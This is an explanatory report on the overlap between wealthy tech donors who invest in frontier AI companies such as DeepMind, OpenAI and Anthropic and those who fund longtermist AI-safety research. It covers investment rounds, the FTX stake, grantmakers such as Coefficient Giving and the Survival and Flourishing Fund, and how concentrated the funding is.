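# Tech billionaires, AI companies and longtermist causes: who funds both, and whether it shapes research

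## Longtermism, its wealthy backers and the question of influence

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Many longtermists work on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, and many rank advanced AI among the largest. A few very rich people, most of whom made their money in technology, fund much of the research on the risk from AI. Several of them have also owned shares in frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

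Critics attack this overlap from opposite sides. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, says that organisations tied to effective altruism, a movement close to longtermism, belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher AI regulation, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Williams (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, that the movement has grown too close to the companies. Each could be right about some organisations, but they disagree about the direction of the money's influence.

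### The ideas behind the giving

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* sets out the three claims on which longtermism rests: future people matter morally, there could be very many of them, and people alive now can affect how good or bad the future is. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes this from strong longtermism, the view that the long-run future is *the* key moral priority of our time. Someone who holds the weaker view can still give most of their money to malaria charities.

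Effective altruism is a movement, partly longtermist, that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces the movement to 2009, when MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Many adherents later took jobs at the leading AI companies, often to work on safety. The movement's spending has been broader than its reputation suggests. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA press kit*, more than 60% of grant money associated with the movement went to global health and development between 2012 and 2023. Because that figure is a twelve-year total, it doesn't show the recent trend. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself*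 (2026) complains that a growing share of the money goes to other effective altruists.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give longtermists a reason to put AI first by comparing it with distributing bednets against malaria, which they estimate saves 0.025 lives per $100. They assume at least a 0.1% chance, over the coming century, of an AI catastrophe as bad as human extinction or worse, and they estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1% of the cases in which it would otherwise happen. On those figures, the $1 billion reduces the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Their most cautious estimate of the future population is 10<sup>14</sup> lives (ten billion people a century for a million years, all on Earth), which makes every $100 as valuable as saving 100 lives. On the same estimate, $100 saves 0.02 lives if spent on pandemic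 prevention and 0.00003 if spent on further asteroid detection, both less than bednets. Of the three risks, only AI beats bednets without counting future lives in space settlements or conscious computers.

Greaves and MacAskill give a second reason. Extinction is a great loss only if the absence of future people is a loss, which some moral philosophers deny. But an AI that seized power might rule over a huge population of humans or conscious machines, and nearly everyone agrees that it matters whether their lives go well.

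Greaves and MacAskill admit that their inputs are uncertain, because nobody has hard data on how much safety a billion dollars buys. Their argument also requires a discount rate on future welfare of zero, or very close to it. Whether a donor needs longtermism to favour AI safety over bednets depends on the inputs. If we count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, and assume the catastrophe would kill them all, the same assumptions yield about 0.008 lives saved per $100, a third of what bednets achieve. If the chance of catastrophe is instead 1%, the bottom of the range that Greaves and MacAskill draw from expert judgement, AI work saves about three times as many lives as bednets. So a person who funds AI safety need not care especially about the distant future, since thinking that the danger is likely and close may be reason enough.

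AI safety here means research intended to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems. AI ethics means research centred on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and loss of accountability. The two overlap. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* is a book chapter by Campos and Schiff on the donors and organisations concerned with extreme AI risk. They point out that people in both camps worry about privacy, manipulation and lost jobs, and that neat descriptions of the camps misrepresent many individuals. The camps still disagree about priorities. Some ethics researchers think talk of extinction is overblown and distracts from harms that existing systems already cause, while some safety researchers answer that a catastrophe would be far worse than those harms. Each side has resented the attention and funding that the other receives, which is one reason it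 matters who funds them.

### Investments and grants

An investor who buys shares in a company owns part of it, gains if it prospers, and may get votes or a seat on the board. A donor who makes a grant gets no ownership or financial return, but can choose not to renew the grant. Losing a grant may matter little to a large company, but it can force a small institute with one main funder to close.

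Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, has funded both a longtermist cause and an AI company. He was the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to study extinction risk from AI. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced him to the founders of DeepMind, and according to Campos and Schiff, Thiel became that company's first investor. The donation and the investment came out of the same social circle, but neither shows by itself that Thiel wanted anything from MIRI's research.

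The legal form of a gift affects how much outsiders can find out about it.

- A private foundation is a non-profit, usually with one family's or one company's money behind it, which American law obliges to spend a set fraction of its assets every year and to open its tax returns to the public.
- A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity: the donor gives up the money, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later, often without the public learning whose account paid for them.
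- A charitable company, usually a limited liability company, is a business that its owner sets up for philanthropic ends, free of the foundation's payout and disclosure rules.

Anthropic chose the last of these for its Public Benefit Fund, which it wholly owns and to which it has committed 5% of its shares. *From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express, 2026) quotes Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, as saying that under this arrangement the company keeps control of decisions and "transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and to keep its equity out of lobbying and political giving.

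### The people

A few names recur throughout the subject.

- Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded two institutes that work on existential risk, invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, as Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* notes, and is the main financier of a grantmaking programme named the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through their private foundation, Good Ventures, largely on the advice of Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that used the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025.
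- Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, one of the two institutes that Tallinn co-founded, helped to found OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI.
- Peter Thiel, as above, gave to MIRI and invested in DeepMind.
- Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for longtermist projects and put money into Anthropic before FTX collapsed in 2022 and a jury convicted him of fraud.
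- Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, funds AI research through his philanthropy and invests in technology companies.
- Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a very large gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute in 2021.
- Anthropic's seven founders, among them the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, came from OpenAI and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company.

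Not all of these funders can be called longtermists. Bankman-Fried publicly embraced effective altruism and was for a time its best-known face. Musk recommended MacAskill's 2022 book on longtermism as a close match for his own philosophy, which is about as close as he has come to adopting the label. Tallinn's case is less clear. *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)*, on the effective altruism movement's own website, introduces him as an effective altruist "for many years", but that description is the editors', not his own. Thiel has turned against people who warn of AI catastrophe. Schmidt and Buterin have not built a public identity around longtermism or effective altruism.

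Tuna uses neither label in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview about her giving. She says she funds AI safety because companies have strong commercial incentives to make AI more capable and no comparable incentive to make sure it is deployed safely. She also says that for most of her time in philanthropy, she cared most about global health.

Anthropic's leaders deliberately keep their distance from effective altruism. eNCA counts Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, as a key figure in the movement's early days and notes that he now distances himself from it. Daniela Amodei, its president, has said that she does not identify with the term, and has compared her position to that of someone who shares parts of a political ideology without belonging to the party. Critics read such remarks as image management after the FTX scandal, and Anthropic's leaders do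 have an incentive to avoid the label. Forlini describes how, by September 2026, officials in the Trump administration were using the movement's name as an insult. But the movement also has no formal membership to deny, and the Centre for Effective Altruism keeps no register of affiliated organisations. Shareholdings, grants and jobs are therefore a better guide than labels to who is connected to whom.

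### Three questions about influence

A conflict of interest exists when a second interest, such as money or a job, could bias a professional judgement. A researcher who reviews a company's safety claims while one of its shareholders pays her salary has a conflict of interest even if her review is faultless. Campos and Schiff see one across the whole field. They write that the people who build AI and the people who try to prevent its harms move in the same social networks, and that this may make leading safety organisations less able to fund work that looks too hostile to the industry. They present this as a possibility. Establishing it would require answering three separate questions, which are whether the ties exist, whether they give anyone power, and whether that power has changed what researchers study.

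Documents can show whether ties exist between wealthy backers, AI companies and longtermist causes. Company filings, court records, foundation tax returns and grant databases show who paid whom, and people's career histories show most of the other ties. The law requires little disclosure from some funders, such as charitable companies and many donor-advised funds, so a missing record there is weak evidence that no tie exists.

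A shareholder's power over a company depends on voting rights, board seats and the company's charter, so a person can own a lot of stock and still have no control. A donor's power depends on the conditions of the grant and how much of the recipient's budget it covers. A funder who supplies 5% of an institute's income is likely to have much less power over it than one who supplies most of it, even if both give the same amount.

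The effect on research is much harder to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the funding. Campos and Schiff cite Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics within the safety community say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would otherwise have gone to other backers or raised money a little earlier, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over OpenAI's approach to safety. The two sides disagree about what would have happened without the grant, and no document records that.

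Funders can also influence a field through their choice of whom to support, without anyone giving in to pressure. Suppose a funder supports only applicants who already believe that AI could cause extinction. Those applicants get salaries and students, others move to different subjects, and after ten years the field has changed although nobody in it has changed their mind. A search for researchers who changed their conclusions to please a donor would miss this selection effect.

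Researchers can also influence donors. Tuna says she changed her mind about AI because of the accumulating evidence of progress and her trust in the colleagues closest to it. If that is right, experts persuaded her before her money influenced the field. MIRI had been working on AI risk since 2005, a decade before she and Moskovitz began funding it, so at least the basic worry did not originate with them.

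The same beliefs may instead explain both the shareholding and the grant. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the group who left OpenAI to start Anthropic believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without limit, and that scale alone would not give them the right values. A rich person who believes both has reason to buy shares in an AI company and to fund safety research, so the two would go together even if neither affected the other.

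Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the question of whether funding shapes research. A formal model can show the conditions under which a funder could redirect a field, but not whether any funder has done so. Studies of papers and careers can show that funded and unfunded researchers work on different things, but it is hard to tell from them whether funders changed researchers' views or chose people who already held them. Testimony from researchers can reveal pressure that never reaches print, but it comes mostly from people with a reason to speak. The nearest thing to an experiment is a funder's sudden exit for reasons unrelated to the research, as when FTX collapsed and its grants stopped. If the same researchers keep working on the same questions with other funding, the first funder probably had little influence on what they studied.

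## Who invested in DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

People who feared what AI might do helped fund three leading AI companies at the start. They held shares in DeepMind until Google bought it, gave money to OpenAI without getting shares, and supplied most of Anthropic's first $700 million. Much larger investors have since joined them. The best figures available are for Anthropic, where that $700 million is about 0.6% of everything the company raised before going public.

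### DeepMind

DeepMind's founders set out to build general AI in 2010, when few investors took that aim seriously. Thiel invested first, after Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders, and Musk and Tallinn followed. Musk told CNBC in 2014 that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, not to make a return.

All three men stopped being shareholders when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. A small investor usually can't stop the founders and other owners from selling. After the sale, any early backers who had hoped to make DeepMind more cautious no longer had a formal way to do so.

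### OpenAI's founding gifts

Musk testified in 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had helped start it in 2015 as a "counterpoint" to DeepMind, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. OpenAI was then a non-profit, so its backers were donors. In December 2015 it announced that donors including Musk, Thiel, its co-founder Sam Altman and Amazon's cloud-computing business had committed $1 billion, and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

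Publicity was one reason for the size of the pledge. In an email that OpenAI published in 2024, Musk urged his co-founders to announce $1 billion because the $100 million they had in mind would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He offered to cover whatever the others didn't give.

Musk gave far less than that. According to Law360, Altman asked him by text message in 2015 for $30 million over five years, and Musk eventually donated $38 million. Reports of the trial differ on when he gave it. Deseret News (2026) dates the gifts to between 2015 and 2017, and *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* dates them to between 2016 and 2020. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, which would include Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant. The total was therefore roughly $130 million, about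 an eighth of the pledge.

Some scholarly accounts repeat the $1 billion as though the backers had paid it, which makes a few rich donors look much more important to OpenAI's growth than they were. Microsoft later invested $13 billion, about a hundred times what the donors gave in total.

OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) describes Musk's $38 million as an investment, but he received no equity for it. He told the court that OpenAI could not take "free funding" as a charity and also enrich the people who ran it. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had misused his gifts by spending them on research and then moving the expertise into a for-profit subsidiary. Evidence at the trial indicated that Musk had agreed to the subsidiary's creation.

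After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint and that Musk said he would appeal. The trial therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises to donors, but it produced good evidence about what Musk gave.

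By then Musk had his own frontier AI company. He started xAI in 2023, and his rocket company SpaceX now owns it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### Anthropic's first two rounds

Anthropic sold shares to investors from the start. A private company usually does this in rounds, issuing new shares at an agreed price. That price multiplied by the total number of shares is the company's valuation. Anthropic announced a first round of $124 million in May 2021. Tallinn led it, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit now named Polaris Ventures. Forge Global's *Anthropic IPO*, a broker's record of the company's rounds, gives a price of $2.57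 a share and a valuation of $623 million, so the investors bought about a fifth of the company.

The lead investor in a funding round often gets a board seat or an observer's place. A director votes and shares legal responsibility for the company's decisions, while an observer can attend and speak at board meetings but not vote. It is unclear which of these roles, if either, Tallinn had at Anthropic, so it is also unclear how much power came with his money.

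In April 2022, Anthropic announced a second, much larger round of $580 million, led by Bankman-Fried. Anthropic said that Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, joined by Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, who both worked for Bankman-Fried's companies. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, cites New York Times reporting that Bankman-Fried put in $500 million for 13.5% of Anthropic. That is 86% of the round. Mutual acquaintances had connected him with Dario Amodei shortly after Amodei left OpenAI, and both men worried about powerful AI.

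Sam Bankman-Fried, using a fortune that turned out to rest on fraud, supplied about 70% of the money in Anthropic's first two rounds. This is the clearest case of a backer close to effective altruism making a large difference to the finances of a frontier AI company, and it lasted about a year.

### What became of the FTX stake

FTX collapsed in November 2022, owing its customers $8 billion that it didn't have. The administrators who took over the bankrupt company sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 to help repay those customers. The buyers included an investment vehicle linked to the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, the Ford Foundation, and the trading firm Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried had his first job.

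The $1.34 billion that Grigera Naón writes Jane Street spent on the shares is almost certainly the price of the whole stake. At Forge Global's price of $11.23 a share for the second round, $500 million buys 44.5 million shares. Anthropic was selling shares at $30 in October 2023 and March 2024, and at that price the 44.5 million shares come to $1.34 billion.

We can use the same figures to follow FTX's stake up to Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, when its shares were first sold on a stock exchange, but we have to account for a share split and dilution. In September 2026 Anthropic replaced each common share with ten and adjusted the early investors' shares to match, so FTX's 44.5 million shares became 445 million but still represented the same fraction of the company. Dilution happens whenever a company issues new shares to investors or staff, because the existing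 shares become a smaller fraction of the total even if their owner sells none.

Anthropic (2026) priced the offering at $83 a share. For the number of shares, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, works from Anthropic's disclosure that the 846.8 million shares in its Public Benefit Fund were 5% of the total. That makes about 16.9 billion shares on a fully diluted basis, which means counting options and other rights to shares as if their holders had already used them. The stake then looks like this, with all prices adjusted for the split:

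| Event | Price per share | Value of the stake | Fraction of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX invests, 2021–22 | $1.12 | $500 million | 13.5% |
| The administrators sell, 2024 | $3.00 | $1.34 billion | about 7% |
| Anthropic goes public, 2026 | $83.00 | $37 billion | about 2.6% |

The stake shrank to about a fifth of its original percentage of Anthropic, but its value rose 74-fold because the company was worth so much more. The 2.6% excludes the new shares that Anthropic sold in the IPO, which dilute the stake slightly further. FTX's creditors received less than three times what Bankman-Fried had paid, and the rest of the gain went to buyers who kept their shares. Bankman-Fried has complained about the sale in an interview, but in 2024 the administrators had to repay customers and couldn't have known that the price would rise another 28-fold.

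Investors in the first round did even better. By the same calculation, $1 million invested in May 2021 and never sold would have been worth about $323 million at the IPO price. If Musk had put the $38 million he gave to OpenAI into Anthropic's first round instead, it would have become about $12 billion.

### Who owns Anthropic now

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator in October, as companies must before going public. The filing must include a table of the shares that directors, senior executives and large holders own, which Lichtenberg used to calculate the founders' wealth. Each of the seven founders owned between 232 million and 244 million shares, or about 1.4% of the company, and together they owned about 10%.

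The rules are much less useful for finding early backers, because an outside investor has to appear in the table only with more than 5% of a class of voting shares. The first round's shares now amount to about 2.9% of the fully diluted total, so no single investor in it is likely to reach the threshold on those shares alone. Tallinn's and Schmidt's current holdings are undisclosed. In June 2026 *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* named Tallinn among the early investors who stood to gain from the offering, which suggests that he still had shares then but doesn't show how many. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began, and many people count him as a founder. But he is not a member of the company through which the seven founders vote, and Lichtenberg found no figure for his stake in the table.

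Anthropic's biggest outside owners are technology companies. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon's and Google's stakes were together worth about $316 billion the day after trading began, more than twice the roughly $142 billion that the seven founders held. More than 400 venture investors also own shares, but no venture firm has more than 5%. Lightspeed Venture Partners, which led a $3.5 billion round in 2025, has less than 2%.

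Several of Anthropic's investors have also backed its main rival, OpenAI. They include Microsoft, Sequoia Capital, Coatue and the Abu Dhabi technology investor MGX, all of which are on Forge Global's list of investors in Anthropic's February 2026 round. The same round included several hedge funds and Founders Fund, the venture firm that Thiel co-founded, according to Institutional Investor's *Anthropic’s backers include who’s who hedge funds*. Thiel has turned against people who warn of AI catastrophe, but his firm has invested in a company that such people helped to start.

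In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic's shareholders seemed to be mostly people who worried about existential risk. Today they look more like the world's large technology investors, many of whom buy into several AI companies because they don't know which will win. Investing in both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 is therefore probably very weak evidence of an investor's views on extinction, which is a problem for critics who treat shared investors as a sign of a longtermist network.

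Most of these investors also gain little control from their shares. The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and many of the shares that Anthropic's business partners hold have no voting rights.

### Did the money speed up a race?

Tallinn, who thinks AI could kill everyone, has given two reasons for investing in companies that build it. As a shareholder, he can hear about a company's plans and raise concerns with it before the public knows of any problem. His investment also displaces money from people who only want growth, since a founder who has already filled a round with investors worried about AI doesn't need theirs. Musk invested in DeepMind to watch it, and funded OpenAI to compete with DeepMind.

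The objection is that each new company gives the others a reason to hurry. A laboratory that spends six months on extra safety tests may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, and this danger grows with the number of laboratories. The history gives the objection some support, because people worried about AI have twice responded to a company they thought unsafe by founding another. Thiel, Musk and Tallinn helped DeepMind to grow. After Google bought it, Musk and others founded OpenAI in response, and a group who distrusted OpenAI's direction later left to found Anthropic. Tallinn acknowledged the problem in 2023, when he told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that Anthropic's founding was also "proliferation".

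Anthropic's growth makes the objection harder to dismiss, because the company has become much more than the modest research laboratory an investor might have pictured in 2021. When Anthropic announced its first round that year, Dario Amodei said it would "concentrate on research in the immediate term". Five years later it took in about $17 billion of revenue in one quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and had committed to spending about $895 billion on infrastructure.

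Defenders of the early investors give several replies, which are hard to reconcile when applied to the same funding round. One is that Anthropic would have found the money anyway. If so, Tallinn and Moskovitz did not speed anything up and only bought shares that someone else would have bought, but they also can't take much credit for the existence of a safety-minded company. If Anthropic did need their money, they deserve credit for its safety research and a share of the blame for any racing it caused.

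Which is closer to the truth probably depends on the year. Forge Global dates the second round to February 2023 and lists Google among the investors. It records $981.5 million for the round, about $400 million more than Anthropic announced. The most likely explanation is that Google bought in later at the price Bankman-Fried had paid. If so, a very large conventional investor was willing to pay the same price within about a year, and without FTX Anthropic might have grown only a little more slowly. There is no similar evidence for the first round, in May 2021, when Anthropic had no product and most of the investors it named already cared about AI risk. That round may well have mattered more than the second, though it was less than a quarter of the size.

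Another reply is based on Anthropic's conduct. The company wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI, not Anthropic, started the public contest by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 Anthropic also published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within a year. That is at least consistent with the hope that a cautious competitor can make others more cautious, though governments were also putting pressure on them. More recently, Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it had paused training of its next model for more than a month over security concerns. The pause was short, but a company that cared only about winning would have had little reason to stop.

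Much of the disagreement about the early investment in Anthropic is about what its founders would have done without investors. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they would presumably have kept improving its models, and there would have been one fewer competitor but a stronger leader. People who think this more likely tend to see the investment as harmless or useful. Others expect that the founders would have gone to universities or non-profits, where their absence from industry might have slowed progress, and they tend to see the investment as a serious mistake.

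Tallinn had money in Anthropic when he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called on all AI laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. Musk also signed the letter, and he started xAI the same year.

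## Who pays for research on existential risk

Most of the charitable money for AI safety research comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through Coefficient Giving. In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed about ten times as much to it as Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin are known in the field mainly for one large gift each to the Future of Life Institute, and Eric Schmidt's safety programmes are small by comparison.

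### Coefficient Giving's grants

Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites an outside count of the grantmaker's published database, which found about $336 million for AI safety since 2017, or 12% of everything it had given. The wiki dates that total to 2024, but it probably stops near the end of 2023, because the same count had already passed $300 million by then. Growth since has been very fast:

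| Year | Committed to AI safety |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $46 million |
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) |

The 2023 figure comes from the outside count that Longterm Wiki cites. The others come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people to work on the problem). Some of the jump between 2023 and 2024 may therefore come from differences in what the two sources count. Those differences don't explain the later growth. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its grants for biosecurity, the other existential risk on which it spends heavily, rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

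A few recipients get much of the money. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three. The three grants come to almost $300 million, close to 30% of a $1 billion annual total. The yearly totals count money promised, much of which recipients will spend later.

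Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the increase. It thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years. It also expects many new donors, and wants organisations to be large enough to use the donors' money well. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is more useful to them than a dollar in two years.

### How Coefficient Giving chooses

Coefficient Giving picks causes first, then looks for grants within them. According to Wikipedia's article *Coefficient Giving*, it tries to move money between causes until the last dollar does about as much good in each. Its staff find most grantees through their own research rather than open applications. A staff member investigates the proposal, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person. Coefficient Giving then recommends the grant to the donor who would fund it.

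That donor is usually Good Ventures. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. Moskovitz and Tuna therefore supplied roughly four-fifths of the total. Moskovitz also sits on the grantmaker's board (Open Philanthropy, *Dustin Moskovitz*), so he helps oversee the organization that advises him.

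The short approval process makes Coefficient Giving unusually fast for a funder of its size. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The drawback of the short process is that two people can decide whether a project gets a sum that few other funders could provide.

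### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn's fund is much smaller and chooses grants very differently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists rounds that add up to roughly $146 million from late 2019 through 2025, including $2 million in late 2019, about $42 million across two rounds in 2023, $24 million in 2024 and $34 million in 2025. Most of this went to work on AI, but Tallinn funds a broad range of causes. In 2025 the fund recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, and earlier grants supported a campaign to give rivers legal rights.

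For each round, the funders choose four to twelve "recommenders", who read the applications and debate them over several meetings. Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant showing how much good the next dollar would do, given what the applicant already has. The curves can't rise, because the most useful spending comes first. A program then goes through the recommenders in turn, each time giving a small amount to the applicant that recommender values most at that point. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* names Tallinn among the designers of the method.

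Suppose there are two recommenders, Ana and Ben, who each have $300,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000. Real rounds use much smaller steps. They score the first, second and third $100,000 for each applicant as follows:

| | Laboratory | Theory group | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 7, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 3, 1 |
| Ben | 5, 4, 2 | 9, 6, 3 | 2, 1, 0 |

1. Ana gives $100,000 to the laboratory, which she scores at 10.
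2. Ben gives $100,000 to the theory group, which he scores at 9.
3. Ana gives the laboratory its second $100,000, because her 7 for that beats her 6 for the course.
4. Ben gives the theory group its second $100,000, at a score of 6.
5. Ana now values a third $100,000 for the laboratory at only 4, so she gives to the course, at 6.
6. Ben gives the theory group its third $100,000, at 3, because he values a third $100,000 for the laboratory at 2.

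The theory group ends up with $300,000, the laboratory with $200,000 and the course with $100,000, so half the money goes to a group Ana considers worthless. If the fund averaged the two sets of scores instead, the laboratory would get $300,000 and the theory group $200,000. If both recommenders had to approve every grant, the theory group would get nothing. Ana also can't gain by exaggerating, because if she multiplied all her scores by ten, she would still rank the applicants in the same order and make the same choices.

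The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) says it designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so the results don't represent the group's average opinion. Unusual research can therefore get funded even if most recommenders dislike it, but one badly mistaken recommender can also direct a lot of money.

The example leaves out the funder, Tallinn, who scores the recommenders much as they score applicants. His scores affect how much each recommender can allocate. If he gave Ana $400,000 and Ben $200,000, the theory group would get only $200,000. He can also ignore the result. In the second half of 2023, the recommenders' scores produced $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at MIT, but Tallinn had already decided on his own to give it $1 million. Tegmark and Tallinn are co-founders of the Future of Life Institute.

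The 2025 round is a good test of whether inviting different kinds of people spreads the money among them. It had a main track with six recommenders and two specialised tracks, for "fairness" and "freedom", with three each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives these results:

| Track | Expected | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main | $6–12 million | $15.0 million |
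| Freedom | $2–4 million | $14.0 million |
| Fairness | $2–4 million | $1.8 million |

A further $3.6 million was allocated through a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's scores. Recommenders on the fairness track, the closest of the three to AI ethics, directed only 5% of the money. These totals depend on both the recommenders' scores and Tallinn's weights, so it isn't clear how much of the gap was his choice. But inviting people with other views to take part doesn't necessarily mean giving them much of the budget.

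The results can also depend heavily on a few people. Of the $1.61 million recommended for MIRI, $1.56 million came from the freedom track and only $46,000 from the main track. Two of the main track's six recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI. Recommenders must declare such conflicts of interest, and the others vote on whether to exclude them from the decision. This may partly explain the difference between the tracks.

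### Musk, Buterin and Schmidt

Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, before he helped found OpenAI. That summer the institute awarded about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy, to 37 research teams chosen through an open competition. The Centre for Effective Altruism later estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017, so Musk's gift was roughly equal to a year of the field's spending. The gift brought university researchers into a subject that a few small institutes had dominated.

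Buterin's gift in 2021 was far larger. The makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him a huge quantity of it without being asked, and he gave much of it away. Politico reported in 2024 that the institute's share was worth about $665 million. That is about twice what Coefficient Giving had spent on AI safety by the end of 2023. However, the institute also works on nuclear weapons and other risks, and it did not spend the money immediately. Some of it has gone to fellowships for doctoral students. The institute also joined Tallinn in funding the second 2023 round, granting about $1.5 million.

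Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy fund AI research through Schmidt Sciences. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a directory of the field's donors, lists $10 million for 27 safety projects in 2025 and estimates $20 million for 2026. It describes the rest of the foundation's AI spending as aimed more at beneficial uses and at making AI more capable. One of those programmes, AI2050, began in 2022 with $125 million to spend over five years. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn also contributed, alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to a fund of over $10 million for outside safety research.

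### How concentrated the funding is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index. To calculate it, we take each funder's share of the total, square it and add up the squares:

H = s<sub>1</sub>² + s<sub>2</sub>² + … + s<sub>n</sub>²

The index is 1 if one funder pays for everything and 0.1 if ten funders pay equal amounts. Squaring the shares makes large ones count for much more than small ones, so leaving out a few minor donors hardly changes the result.

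Four large funders have announced usable figures for 2025. They are Coefficient Giving ($351 million), the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy ($60 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($34 million) and Schmidt Sciences ($10 million). Their shares are 77.1%, 13.2%, 7.5% and 2.2%, which gives

H = 0.771² + 0.132² + 0.075² + 0.022² ≈ 0.62

Funding is about as concentrated as it would be if 1.6 equal funders paid for everything. American competition authorities treat a market with an index above 0.18 as highly concentrated. Adding the bulletin's less certain figures for two smaller funders, Macroscopic Ventures ($30 million) and Manifund ($6 million), lowers the index only to 0.53. The bulletin has no entry for the Future of Life Institute and, by its own account, may count some money twice because funders give to one another.

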